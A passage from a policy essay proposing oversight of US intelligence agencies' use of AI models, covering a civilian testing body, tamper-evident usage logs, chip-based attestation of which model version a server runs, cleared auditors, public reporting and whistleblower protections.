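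These cases suggest that adequate oversight needs a civilian tester to decide whether a model is dangerous, even if the NSA writes and runs the hacking tests. CAISI, which the government renamed CAISSI in 2026, is now too weak for this role and too close to the White House. Raising its $10 million budget to the level of its British counterpart's would cost about $70 million more a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for national intelligence in 2027. Finding the experts would be harder than raising the budget, because the NSA and the companies want the same people. The agencies can fairly object that giving a second body access to unreleased models gives spies a second target. The government could reduce this risk by having both bodies work on the same secure machines.

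Overseers also need records of what an agency did with a model, with the entries linked by codes so that nobody can quietly edit them. Storage is cheap. If an agency sends a model ten million requests a day and each record takes 8,000 bytes, a year's records come to about 29 terabytes:

10,000,000 × 8,000 × 365 ≈ 29,000,000,000,000 bytes

But anyone who stole these records would learn exactly what the agency knew and what it wanted to find out. So the records should stay on the agency's own network, under the control of the inspector general rather than the analysts' managers, and only the codes need to go outside.

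Next, somebody must be able to check which version of a model is running. A hash, or fingerprint, can match two files but cannot show which of them a distant server has loaded. Some chips can supply the missing proof:

1. The company registers a fingerprint of the whole service, including the weights, any add-ons, the system prompt and the filters.
2. When the server starts, a protected part of the chip calculates the fingerprint of what it loads.
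3. The auditor sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprint, using a key that the company cannot extract.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the registered one.

The random number prevents the server from replaying an old answer. Apple has used this kind of system for its cloud AI since 2024. It publishes the fingerprints of the software, and its customers' phones send data only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version. If AI companies did this for their weights, a special copy for certain users would have to appear on the list, where people could ask about it. The check cannot show that the listed version is clean, and an agency able to break into the chip could defeat it.

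The proposal would mostly require engineering work, and would cause some delay whenever a company changes its filters in a hurry. There is little reason to keep the fingerprints of public models secret, since a fingerprint reveals only that something has changed. For a classified copy, even the timing of updates might be informative, so its list of fingerprints could stay inside the government.

Fingerprints and records are of little use unless someone independent examines them. Outside auditors would need security clearances, which can take many months, and enough access to see training data as well as answers. The executive grants the clearances and can revoke them with very little court review under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. An auditor who expects to lose her clearance, and with it her career, for reporting a problem may decide that the problem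 is not so serious. Congress could require the executive to give it written reasons before removing an auditor. Agencies will object that every additional person with access may leak. This is true, but it is a better reason to limit the number of auditors to about a dozen than to have none.

Their findings should go to Congress on a fixed schedule, with a shorter version for the public. The public version could give:

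- how many models the government reviewed, and how long each review took;
- how many changes to public models it requested, and how many the companies made;
- how many software flaws it found, and how many it revealed.

An enemy could do very little with these numbers. If early totals were so small that they pointed to one operation, the government could publish ranges, as it did for surveillance orders after 2013. The intelligence committees would need the details behind the numbers, and more staff who understand how companies train models. Notifying only eight leaders, who often cannot consult their staff, would not be enough for a technical question such as whether a fine-tuned model still follows its rules.

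The last protection is for people who know about a change that was never logged. An intelligence employee who sees wrongdoing can go to an inspector general and then to the committees. Under the Senate's bill, the inspector general would have seven days to tell the employee how to contact the committees without breaking security rules, which would remove an easy way to delay the report. The engineer in the second case has a less certain route, because intelligence whistleblower laws may not cover him if his company is not a contractor for the agency. California has protected some AI employees since January 2026, but mainly when they report catastrophic dangers, and weak encryption for one foreign bank would probably not qualify.

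Congress could let any employee of an AI company report a secret government request to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, even if the official who made the request had told the employee to keep quiet. Some reports would be mistaken, and a few might endanger a lawful operation. The agencies could reasonably require that whoever receives the report hold a clearance and that the employee not go to the press first. It would be harder to justify leaving employees with nobody to tell, as happened to Crypto AG's engineers, who noticed the weaknesses in their cipher machines and could report them only to managers who already knew.
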